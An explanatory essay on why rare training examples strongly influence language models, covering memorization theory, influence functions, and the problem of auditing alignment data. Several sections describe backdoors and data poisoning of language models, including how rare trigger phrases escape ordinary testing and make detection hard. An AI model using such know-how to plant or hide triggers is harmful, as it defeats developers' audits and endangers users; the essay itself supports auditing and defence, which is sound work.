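# Why rare training examples have outsized influence, and what this means for auditing alignment data

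## Rare training examples, influence and the auditing question

Data attribution research traces a machine learning model's behavior back to examples in its training data. This matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers set much of a model's behavior, such as which requests it refuses and the style of its replies, through collections of examples too large for anyone to read. A few hundred of these examples, sometimes fewer, can produce a lasting pattern in the model's behavior. To find them, an auditor needs to know how an example affects a model.

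### How examples change a model

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. In *SoK*, a review of research on memorization, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) describe many learning algorithms as a search for the parameter values that minimize the total loss over the training set.

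The gradient guides that search. For one example, the gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss on that example would rise if the parameter went up slightly. A training step takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. In the simplest case, an example affects the model only through its gradient, and the other examples in its batch also contribute to each step. The gradient is a straight-line approximation that is accurate for small changes from the current parameter values, so estimates that extend it over a whole training run can be wrong.

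Developers train models in stages. Pretraining teaches the model general patterns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues training on a far smaller set that the developer chose for a purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US standards agency NIST, illustrates the sequence with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from ideal answers, then from human comparisons between answers, and finally from rewards.

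Alignment data is the data used in these later stages. A demonstration is a prompt with a good response, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and training makes the better response more likely relative to the other. With graded outputs, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

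Few developers publish this material. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for its open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The chat version was then trained on 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 preference pairs, many of which the team made by pairing a large model's response with a much smaller model's. For reinforcement learning, the team assembled roughly 100,000 prompts for the reasoning version and adapted them for the chat version. The chat demonstrations include only 69 that the team labels "hardcoded", and the reasoning version's 2,268,468 demonstrations include only 290 about the model's identity, or 0.013% of the set. Presumably the team expected groups this small to have an effect, since it kept them as separate datasets.

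### Influence and memorization

To say that an example had an effect is to compare two worlds, one in which the developer trained on it and one in which the developer left it out. The influence of example *i* is the difference in the model's expected behavior between the two:

influence of *i* = expected behavior after training with *i* − expected behavior after training without *i*

The behavior must be measurable, and in data attribution it is called the query. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) studied image classifiers and measured the probability of a correct answer on a given image. Researchers studying language models more often measure the loss on a given text.

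The definition includes the word "expected" because training is partly random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that two runs on the same dataset can produce different models, since the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches vary. A difference between one model trained with the example and one trained without it may be due to chance, so the definition averages over many runs. But averaging can hide effects that an auditor would want to know about. An example that made half of the resulting models more harmful and the other half less harmful by the same amount would have an influence of zero.

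Memorization, which Feldman and Zhang also call self-influence, is the special case in which the query is the model's answer to example *i*. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since a model that can recite a famous speech has not memorized any one copy in this sense if a thousand other copies would have taught it the same lines.

In a hypothetical case, a company fine-tunes a model on 100,000 customer-service conversations. In only one of them, example *i*, a beekeeper asks which form to file before moving hives across a county line, and the reply is "Form 27-B". The company trains 1,000 models on the full set and 1,000 on the set without *i*, then counts how often each group gives a particular answer.

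| Question, and the answer counted | With *i* | Without *i* | Influence of *i* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beekeeper's question word for word; "Form 27-B" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| The same question in other words; "Form 27-B" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Which form to file before selling honey; "Form 27-B", which is wrong | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| The capital of France; "Paris" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The top row shows memorization, and the other rows show influence on something else. In the third row, the example did some harm where nobody reading it would have thought to look.

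If the set instead contains ten copies of the conversation, models trained on all ten might give "Form 27-B" with probability 0.97, and models trained on nine with probability 0.96. Each copy then has an influence of 0.01, but removing all ten would bring the probability down to 0.05. Each example in a group can therefore have a score close to zero even when the group is wholly responsible for a behavior.

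Real text behaves much like this. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they measured how much more accurately models predicted its tokens when they had been trained on it than when they had not. The difference in accuracy was 0.65 for a news item written entirely in capital letters and 0.04 for a templated notice about stock options, which had many near-duplicates.

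Influence is harder to define in reinforcement learning because the model produces its own later training data. Leaving out one graded response can change every response that follows. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts those downstream changes as part of the effect to be measured. Deleting one entry from the finished log while holding the rest fixed measures a different quantity and may give a different result.

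### Poisoned examples and backdoors

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker, or a researcher imitating one, has planted to teach a model an unwanted behavior. Attackers can plant these examples on the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that developers also often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whose staff an attacker could join. This second route is relevant to alignment data, but they say researchers have studied its practicality much less than that of web poisoning.

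A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a model might comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse if the request includes an odd phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because testers don't type that phrase. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use for the attack to work, since a common one would degrade the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious.

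### What counts as rare

People may call a training example rare because examples like it make up a small share of the data, because there are few of them, or because its content is unusual. The same number of examples makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. Souly and colleagues backdoored models of several sizes with 250 documents each, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016%, about a twentieth of that share, for the largest.

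An example can also be rare in its content. A fine-tuning set of a million examples might include a long-division exercise and an example containing a trigger phrase found nowhere else in the set. Each is a millionth of the set. But thousands of other exercises also teach division, so a model trained without this one divides just as well, whereas no other example could teach a response to the phrase. Rarity of content matters most for influence, so a rare example here means one whose relevant features few other examples in the set share. Its other features can be common. The example with the trigger phrase may otherwise be an ordinary cooking question, and a reader skimming for odd material would pass over it.

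Unusual content does not guarantee influence either. Zhang and colleagues found low memorization for the hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, because even models trained on them failed to learn them.

### The auditing question

The auditing question is whether anyone can find the few examples in a fine-tuning set of perhaps a million that would install a harmful behavior. An attacker need not have planted them. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that turns the model's internal states into text, and found that those states strongly represented the user's real first language as a foreign one. They guessed that some fine-tuning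 examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and a search of the data found such examples.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case involving graded outputs. Its models had begun using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward meant to encourage that personality scored creature words more highly in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The pattern had also spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen the personality. The next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it showed the same pattern.

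In both cases people noticed a symptom, formed a hypothesis and searched the data for something they could describe. Data attribution aims to shorten this process by scoring every training example for its contribution to the query. It can sometimes find examples that a search for similar text misses. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents one such method, reports a small audit of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The audit searched for examples that two gradient-based methods each ranked first for many queries and that text similarity failed to retrieve. One result was a demonstration in which the user requests a hateful monologue as part of a story about an alternate reality, and the response adds a disclaimer and then complies. This single hand-picked example is little evidence of how many others like it the methods missed.

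Turning that anecdote into a dependable audit faces four obstacles, which call for different remedies. The most obvious is the amount of computation. Estimating a probability to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 training runs, and according to Feldman and Zhang, the direct method repeats those runs for every example left out. For a million examples, that is 100 million fine-tuning runs. Influence functions avoid the retraining. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that they estimate how very slightly reducing an example's weight would shift the final parameters, and how that shift would change the loss on the query. The calculation uses gradients and the curvature of the loss, which is represented by a table with one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical version relies on shortcuts.

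These shortcuts may be inaccurate. The theory behind influence functions assumes that training has converged to the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, which is rarely true of large neural networks. Usynin and colleagues cite several studies in which influence scores correlated poorly with the results of actual retraining, and they prefer retraining for measuring memorization when there is enough compute. An auditor also needs the scores to be accurate for rare examples in particular, because a method could rank the many common examples correctly and still misrank the few rare ones that cause the behavior.

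Some effects come from several training examples together. The ten copies of the beekeeper's conversation are relatively easy to find because they look alike. But examples that are harmful only in combination could look nothing like each other, and a set of a million examples contains about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

The remaining obstacle is not knowing what to look for. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports some success in ranking real fine-tuning examples by their contribution to an "evil" trait and training only on the safest, but the trait was chosen beforehand. Without a query, an auditor could still rank examples by memorization alone. In the collections Zhang and colleagues studied, the most memorized examples were mostly text in capitals, tables and pages in several languages, nearly all presumably harmless. Backdoors are even harder to find, because a query that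 exposed one would normally have to contain the trigger, which the auditor doesn't have.

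## Why accurate learning requires memorizing rare examples

A developer worried about rare harmful examples could try to train a model that no single example changes much, but this can make the model less accurate. Standard learning theory treats memorization as fitting noise instead of a pattern, and its remedy is regularization, which penalizes a model for being complex enough to fit every oddity in its data. But deep learning typically produces classifiers that fit 95 to 100% of their training examples, including mislabeled ones, even when they get only 50 to 80% of new examples right. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, suggested this is because an algorithm that does not memorize uncommon kinds of example is less accurate than it could be when they make up much of the data.

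### A model of data with a long tail

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, or groups of similar examples. Photos labeled "bird" show many species, some close up, some in the sky and some half hidden by leaves. Each combination of species and view is a subpopulation. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones, called the long tail, together make up a large share of the photos.

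In the basic version of the model, a learning problem comes about in four steps:

1. Each of N subpopulations receives a frequency, which is the chance that a randomly chosen example belongs to it. The frequencies come from random draws on a list of possible values, called the prior, rescaled so that they add up to 1.
2. Each subpopulation receives one correct label, through a random process that ignores the frequencies.
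3. The learning algorithm receives n random examples with their labels and produces a classifier.
4. The classifier labels new examples from the same mixture. Its error is the chance that it gets one wrong.

The algorithm can use the prior, which gives roughly how many common and rare subpopulations to expect, but it has no access to the frequency of any particular subpopulation.

The result matters most when nobody could guess a subpopulation's label without seeing one of its members. The beekeeper's question is an example, because thousands of conversations about other forms would not reveal that the answer is Form 27-B.

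### The cost of an unfitted example

An algorithm fits a training example if the resulting classifier gives that example its training label. A singleton is an example whose subpopulation appears nowhere else in the training set. Feldman's theorem sets a floor under the error of any algorithm, whatever its design:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of unfitted singletons

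The lowest achievable error is above zero because some subpopulations never appear in the training set, and even the best algorithm has to guess their labels. The other quantity, τ₁ ("tau one"), is the extra error from leaving one singleton unfitted.

That price is the frequency to expect of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once. If a subpopulation has frequency α, the chance that exactly one of the n examples comes from it is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), since any of the n examples could be the one and the other n − 1 must all come from elsewhere. Averaging α over the possible frequencies, with those chances as weights, gives

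τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where E is the average over the frequencies that the prior can produce, and the factor n has canceled. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, describe the same quantity as a plain probability. It is the chance that a new example comes from a given subpopulation when the training set contains exactly one member of it. A classifier with the wrong label for that subpopulation makes an error each time this happens, so each unfitted singleton adds τ₁ to the expected error. Choosing carefully which singletons to leave unfitted does not help, because the labels carry no information about the frequencies.

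Feldman calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, or roughly one in 100,000. This is tiny, but about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. Getting all of them wrong would add 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8 percentage points, to an algorithm's error. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess is right a tenth of the time, so guessing on the singletons adds about 7 points. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, and the guessing algorithm would have an error of about 22%.

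A long tail has this effect only if it includes subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, which appear about once in a dataset of n examples. If every subpopulation is much more common or much rarer than that, the dataset can still contain many singletons, but almost none of their subpopulations will appear again. Feldman proves that ignoring these singletons then barely increases error.

Collecting more data does not necessarily solve this problem, because as subpopulations that appeared once become common, rarer ones appear for the first time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that in Zipf-like data, the share of items seen exactly once often stays constant as datasets grow.

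A model can fit an example without memorizing it if it would have learned the label from other data anyway. But when nothing else in the data reveals a singleton's label, the algorithm can fit the example only by memorizing it. Feldman also shows that the average memorization score over a training set is almost exactly the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

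### Useful and useless examples look alike

Many singletons are not worth memorizing. In the Zipf case, applying the formula for τ₁ to separate bands of subpopulations gives an idea of how many:

| Subpopulations, from most to least common | Share of all singletons | Share of the accuracy gained by fitting singletons |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,400, each expected at least once in the dataset | 11% | 40% |
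| Next 20,600 | 57% | 51% |
| Last 25,000 | 31% | 8% |

An algorithm that knew how frequent each subpopulation was could ignore the rarest half, which contain nearly a third of the singletons, with little loss of accuracy. Without the frequencies, it can't tell a singleton whose subpopulation will soon appear again from one whose subpopulation never will, so a near-optimal algorithm has to fit both.

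Brown and colleagues construct an extreme case in which half of all new examples come from about n moderately rare subpopulations and the other half come from a practically endless supply of one-off kinds. Both halves produce many singletons. Ignoring the one-offs would barely reduce accuracy, but nothing distinguishes them from the other singletons.

The argument still applies when a few percent of the labels are wrong at random. A singleton's label is still much more likely to be right than any alternative, so an algorithm does best on average by fitting every singleton, including the mislabeled ones. Feldman shows that the bound still holds if the added error from not fitting each singleton is multiplied by the margin by which its given label is more probable than the next most likely label. In a subpopulation with many examples, a wrong label can be detected from the other examples, so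 memorizing it is unnecessary and can do harm.

The same ambiguity would presumably help an attacker who plants a poisoned example in an otherwise empty part of the dataset. The theory includes no attacker, but an algorithm that fits every singleton because it cannot tell good ones from bad will also fit a planted one. An attacker who plants several examples that agree with each other has an even greater advantage. The full theorem also gives the error added by failing to fit a subpopulation that appears twice, three times or more. In the Zipf case, this added error rises from 0.47/n for one example to about 1.1/n for two and 9/n for ten, because a kind of example that has appeared ten times is probably fairly common.

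In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that this theory groups valid but unusual examples with noise. They cite tests other researchers have proposed for separating the two. One is to train several models and measure how much their predictions for an example differ, assuming they differ less for a valid rare example than for an outlier.

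Such tests are consistent with the theorem because they use information that its simple model leaves out, such as resemblances between subpopulations. A photo of a bus labeled "bird" is suspicious because it looks like other buses. An incorrect form number can't be spotted by resemblance, so the assumption that good and bad singletons look alike is probably safer for arbitrary facts than for pictures.

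### The price of limiting memorization

A rival explanation is that memorization is merely harmless. Researchers have proved that for some problems an algorithm can fit noisy training data perfectly and still do about as well as possible on new data. Feldman argues that these proofs cannot explain why the most accurate systems memorize, because other algorithms do equally well on those problems without fitting the noise.

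Evidence from differential privacy suggests that memorization is useful. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single example changes the trained model much, which is close to what the worried developer wanted. In one comparison that Feldman cites, training with this guarantee lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photos of house numbers. Other researchers found that most of the examples these models get wrong are outliers or atypical. Better techniques will probably close some of the accuracy gap, but if the theory is right, they cannot close all of it.

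The loss in accuracy is also greater for smaller groups. Feldman calculates the effect of capping every memorization score at 0.5 in a problem with ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations. The cap lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 training examples and by about 3.5 with 10,000. If a dataset combined two groups of these sizes, the smaller group would lose more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one. A developer who capped the influence of every example in a fine-tuning set would likewise weaken the effect of rare examples the team had included on purpose, as well as unwanted ones.

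### Feldman and Zhang's experiments

The theorem concerns an idealized mixture, and nobody can directly measure how frequent each subpopulation is in a real dataset. Feldman and Zhang therefore tested two of the theorem's consequences on image classifiers. The first is that memorized examples should contribute more to a classifier's accuracy than random ones. The second is that many memorized examples should each improve accuracy on a few similar new images.

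They first needed a memorization score for every training image. To avoid retraining separately for every image, they made each run serve for all the images at once. They trained each model on a random 70% of the training set, which meant that any given image was in the data for about 70% of the models and missing for about 30%. The score of an image is then

share of models trained with the image that label it correctly − share of models trained without it that label it correctly

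To get the image's influence on a test image, they compared the same two groups of models on the test image instead.

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, which has more than a million photos in 1,000 categories, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 categories. For any given ImageNet image, about 1,400 of the 2,000 models were trained on it and about 600 were not. By Feldman and Zhang's error formula, this split keeps the typical error of a score below about 0.05.

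The estimate differs slightly from the effect of removing one image from the full dataset, because the rest of the training set varies too. This variation helps when an image has one near-duplicate. Removing either copy from the full dataset changes little, but 30% of the random subsets lack the duplicate, and in those the other copy has an effect that can be measured. The benefit shrinks quickly as the number of duplicates grows. If an image has nine, only about one subset in 50,000 lacks them all.

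On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing an equally large random set. The difference is modest, but the theory does not predict that every memorized image is valuable. Among highly memorized images, Feldman and Zhang found a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. They also found little memorization in a dataset of handwritten digits, which vary much less than photos and have many examples per category.

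The second consequence is more specific to the theory. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same category in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images. Of those test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image.

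In most pairs the images looked alike. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same session, which are artifacts of how people assembled the datasets. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and those mostly showed similar subjects photographed in different sessions.

For CIFAR-100, the researchers also retrained without the training images in such pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The benefit of memorizing those training images was therefore almost entirely limited to the test images paired with them.

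This is good evidence that individual memorized examples can matter, but the 1,462 test images are only 2.9% of the ImageNet test set, and most memorized training images had no detectable partner. The lack of partners is partly expected, because the test set is about 1/25 the size of the training set and contains few members of any rare subpopulation. The experiments show only that memorization helped these networks. The claim that every accurate algorithm must memorize still depends on the theorem and its assumptions.

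Thousands of training runs take a lot of compute, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and froze everything except its last layer. For each random subset, they then trained only a new last layer, which was 720 times faster. This method found 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25, whereas full retraining had found 18,099.

The shortcut failed because most of the memorization happens in the earlier layers. Those layers had already learned from every image, and they represented the unusual ones much like ordinary images of the same category. Even the models meant to exclude an image had therefore, in effect, been trained on it. A faster method of estimating influence could fail for the same reason if it uses only the last layer.

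### Memorizing details that do not matter

So far, memorizing an example has meant keeping its label, but language models sometimes keep far more. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could extract at least 0.85% of the training data of the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The extracted text included personal addresses, which seem useless for predicting anything else. Brown and colleagues proved that, for some problems, accurate learning requires even this kind of memorization.

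One of their learning problems is a simplified version of next-word prediction. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string of d random bits. A training example contains the subpopulation's name and the start of its string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped by noise. The label is the next bit. Test questions have the same form but can stop at a different point.

Suppose a subpopulation appears only once in the training set. A later question could be about any bit of its string, and the algorithm can't tell which bits in the training example were flipped by noise. To get close to the lowest achievable error, it has to store nearly all of the example, including the noise.

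Another problem is to recognize which subpopulation an example belongs to. Each subpopulation fixes the values of a few features and leaves the rest random. An algorithm that sees several examples from a subpopulation can identify the fixed features, because they are the same in every example. If it sees only one, it can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to keep a large part of the example, and most of what it keeps is random. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this sort, then attacked them and recovered, on average, over 97% of the bits of the singleton examples.

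More examples reduce the need to memorize, at a rate that depends on the data. In the problem with fixed and random features, Feldman and colleagues found that each additional example from a subpopulation cuts the necessary memorization to roughly a quarter of its previous level. But when a subpopulation consists of points scattered around a center, the necessary amount falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so ten examples still require about a tenth as much as one. Accurate learning can therefore require some memorization even of examples that aren't unique.

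These proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language and images. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the algorithm cannot separate the two.

### From image labels to language-model behavior

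A language model that predicts the next token is a classifier whose labels are tokens. Feldman and colleagues use this to argue that the theory applies to language models. Such models represent texts with similar meanings as nearby points, so a body of text looks like a mixture of clusters, and in many kinds of natural data the frequencies of such clusters have a long tail. The argument is plausible, but it does not rest on measurements of the clusters in any actual model. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, using influence functions.

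A model needs to memorize an alignment example mainly when it can't predict the response from other examples. It can easily predict a refusal to help with a burglary from other refusals, but not a form number, the name it should give for its developer, or the response to a meaningless trigger phrase. The theory therefore applies more to the arbitrary parts of alignment data, including backdoors, than to general norms.

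The same kind of counting applies to false statements by language models. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as people's birthdays, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. Apart from some correction terms, the bound equals the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

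The share of facts seen once estimates how much the training data missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The model does not necessarily fail on the facts it saw once. In the Zipf case, about 17% of the training examples are singletons, and about 17% of new examples come from subpopulations missing from the training set. Guessing among ten labels on those new examples produces the unavoidable error of about 15%.

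Unlike the classifier in Feldman's theorem, which has to give a label, a language model can answer that it does not know. The bound of Kalai and colleagues assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often it is right. Pretraining encourages calibration, but later training can undo it. A fine-tuned model that declined to answer questions about rare facts could avoid errors without memorizing those facts, but it would be less helpful.

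Memorization is also harder to measure in language, because a model can nearly always learn part of the answer from other text. *TRAP* (2026) explains that comparing models trained with and without a text removes much of this problem, because whatever they learn from the rest of the data cancels out. *TRAP* also shows that a single pair of such models gives an estimate that is correct on average if the data is split at random. That estimate can still be far off for a particular text.

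*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further complication with this comparison. The comparison model, which is trained without the text, has a loss on it that first falls as the model learns the language, then rises as the model starts to memorize other texts. Late in training, part of the gap between the two models' losses may therefore come from the comparison model getting worse. The paper proposes a stricter standard, which counts a text as memorized only once the loss of the model trained on it drops below the comparison model's lowest loss on that text.

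Other parts of the theory fit fine-tuning less well. The theorem assumes that new examples come from the same mixture as the training data, but developers choose alignment data, and a topic's share of the fine-tuning set may not match its share of users' requests. A lone example is therefore worth far more than τ₁ if users raise its topic every day, and nothing if nobody raises it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a particular model fits its rare examples, and Zhang and colleagues' language models did not fit the hardest ones.

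The biggest gap is that Feldman's theory does not explain why ChatGPT's goblin metaphors spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality. Feldman gets from a single example to a whole subpopulation by assuming that a classifier's answer on a training example tends to match its answers on similar examples. This holds for methods that copy the label of the nearest training example, and Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers and considers it likely for deep networks. The assumption would explain why the beekeeper's conversation also changes the answer to a reworded version of the question.

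*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples also help with new inputs that combine their features. If so, a rare example could affect answers well outside its own subpopulation. But those inputs would still share features with the memorized examples, whereas some behavior that spreads after fine-tuning appears in conversations with no obvious connection to the training data.

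## Why an example with uncommon features moves a model more

Feldman's theory explains why an accurate algorithm has to fit rare examples, but not how gradient descent does so. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, each has an equal share in the average loss, but how far it moves the model's parameters depends on the other examples. A rare example can move them further than a common one because almost no other examples limit its effect, while thousands limit the effect of a common one. The influence function expresses this as a formula.

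### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how much a fitted model depends on single data points. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. The derivation starts with parameters that minimize the average loss over n training examples. Instead of deleting example *i* outright, it changes the example's weight by a small amount ε, so that training minimizes

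average loss + ε × loss on *i*

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average. Setting ε to −1/n therefore deletes *i*, and setting it to +1/n adds a second copy. The rest takes four steps:

1. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the gradient of the average loss plus ε times gᵢ must equal zero, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on *i*.
2. When ε moves slightly away from zero, the minimum shifts. The gradient of the average loss changes by the curvature H times the shift, so H × shift + ε × gᵢ = 0.
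3. Solving for the shift gives −ε × H⁻¹gᵢ, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature. Deleting the example (ε = −1/n) therefore shifts the parameters by about (1/n) × H⁻¹gᵢ.
4. The loss on the query changes by its own gradient, g_q, times that shift.

The result is

rise in query loss when *i* is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_q · H⁻¹gᵢ

A positive value means the example was helping with the query. *Under the Influence* points out that Koh and Liang's version has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to the example. Researchers often drop the 1/n, which is the same for every example and so doesn't affect the ranking. The formula is approximate because it extrapolates linearly from ε = 0 to −1/n.

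The factors can be compared to a weight hanging from a spring, which stretches by the force divided by the stiffness. The example's gradient is the force, the curvature is the stiffness, and the query's gradient measures how much the resulting movement affects the model's behavior on the query. If many examples depend on a direction in parameter space, moving that way quickly raises the average loss, so the curvature is high and a given force moves the parameters only a little. The same force moves them further in a direction that few examples depend on, because the curvature there is low. Koh and Liang describe the inverse curvature as the "resistance" of the other training points to the example's removal.

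Koh and Liang showed why the curvature factor is needed with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of 7s made the model worse at recognizing a test image of a 7. The formula misses this without the curvature, because pixel values are never negative, which makes every 7 appear to help and every 1 appear to hurt. For a ten-digit classifier, they also removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained. The changes in loss closely matched the formula's predictions, but that classifier was a logistic regression, which has the bowl-shaped loss that the theory assumes.

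### A regression with one rare feature

The effect of curvature is easiest to see in a small regression. Suppose each of n = 100,000 training examples has one of two features. The rare feature appears in k = 10 examples and the common one in the other 99,990. The model has one weight per feature and predicts that weight for every example with the feature. The loss is half the squared error, so training sets each weight to the average target of the examples with that feature. The residual e is an example's target minus the model's prediction.

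For one of the ten rare examples, the gradient with respect to the rare weight is −e. The curvature in that direction is k/n, because only k of the n examples have a loss that depends on the weight. Removing the example therefore moves the weight by

(1/n) × (n/k) × (−e) = −e/k

Because n cancels, the effect of removing a rare example does not depend on the total number of examples. Removing a common example moves the common weight by −e/(n − k). With a residual of 0.5, 10 rare examples and 100,000 common ones, removing a rare example moves its weight by 0.05 and removing a common one moves its weight by 0.000005, so the rare example has about 10,000 times the effect. If the developer then adds 9.9 million common examples, the effect of removing a common example falls to a hundredth of what it was, while the effect of removing a rare one stays at 0.05.

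This greater influence is confined to a few inputs. A query without the rare feature has no slope along the rare weight, so the rare example's influence score on that query is zero. Removing a rare example changes the predictions for ten training examples by e/10 each, while removing a common one changes 99,990 predictions by e/99,990 each. The total change is e in both cases, but the rare example's effect is concentrated on inputs that ordinary tests seldom include.

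The rare examples can also have the common feature, like a cooking question that contains a trigger phrase. The other 99,990 examples still determine the common weight, and the rare weight makes up the remaining difference. Removing one of the ten rare examples still moves the rare weight by −e/10.

### Leverage and the example that seems to do nothing

Statisticians call the amount an example's prediction moves when its own target moves by 1 its leverage, h. If the prediction is an average of k targets, moving one target by 1 moves the average by 1/k, so h is 1/k. Leverage depends only on the features in the data and lies between 0 and 1. The leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, which is two here. Those of the ten rare examples add up to 1, as much as those of the other 99,990 together.

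In linear regression, leverage also gives the exact effect of leaving an example out. The model's error on the example grows from e to e/(1 − h). For a group of k, this means the weight moves by e/(k − 1), slightly more than the influence function's e/k. Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, set the two formulas side by side. The exact one uses the curvature of the remaining data, whereas the influence function also includes the curvature contributed by the example being removed. In effect, it counts the example as part of the resistance to its own removal. This makes little difference for common examples but a large one for rare ones:

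| Examples sharing the feature (k) | Leverage (h) | Movement by the influence function | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,990 | 0.00001 | 0.00001e | 0.00001e |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1e | 0.11e |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5e | e |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | everything learned from the example |

In the last row, the worst case, only one example has the feature, so training sets the weight equal to that example's target. The residual is then zero, which makes the gradient and the influence function's estimate zero too. But no other example affects this weight, so without this one it would stay at its starting value. If it started at 0 and the target is 1, removing the example changes the prediction from 1 to 0. The exact formula, e/(1 − h), is undefined here because it becomes 0/0.

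Developers often add weight decay, a slight pull toward zero, to training. This makes both formulas usable, but the estimate is still wrong. If the weight decay penalty has a hundredth of the curvature of the example's loss, the weight settles at 0.99. The influence function then predicts that removing the example would lower the weight by 0.0098, about a hundredth of the true drop of 0.99.

An example's pull on the model's score for the correct token is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model assigns that token. The pull rarely reaches zero, because language models rarely assign a probability of exactly 1, but it falls from 0.95 to 0.01 if training raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.99. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes this decline as a "low-loss penalty", a term from Hammoudeh and Lowd. Because confidently predicted examples have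 small gradients, gradient-based methods consistently rate them as uninfluential, while mispredicted or abnormal examples can look influential for every query.

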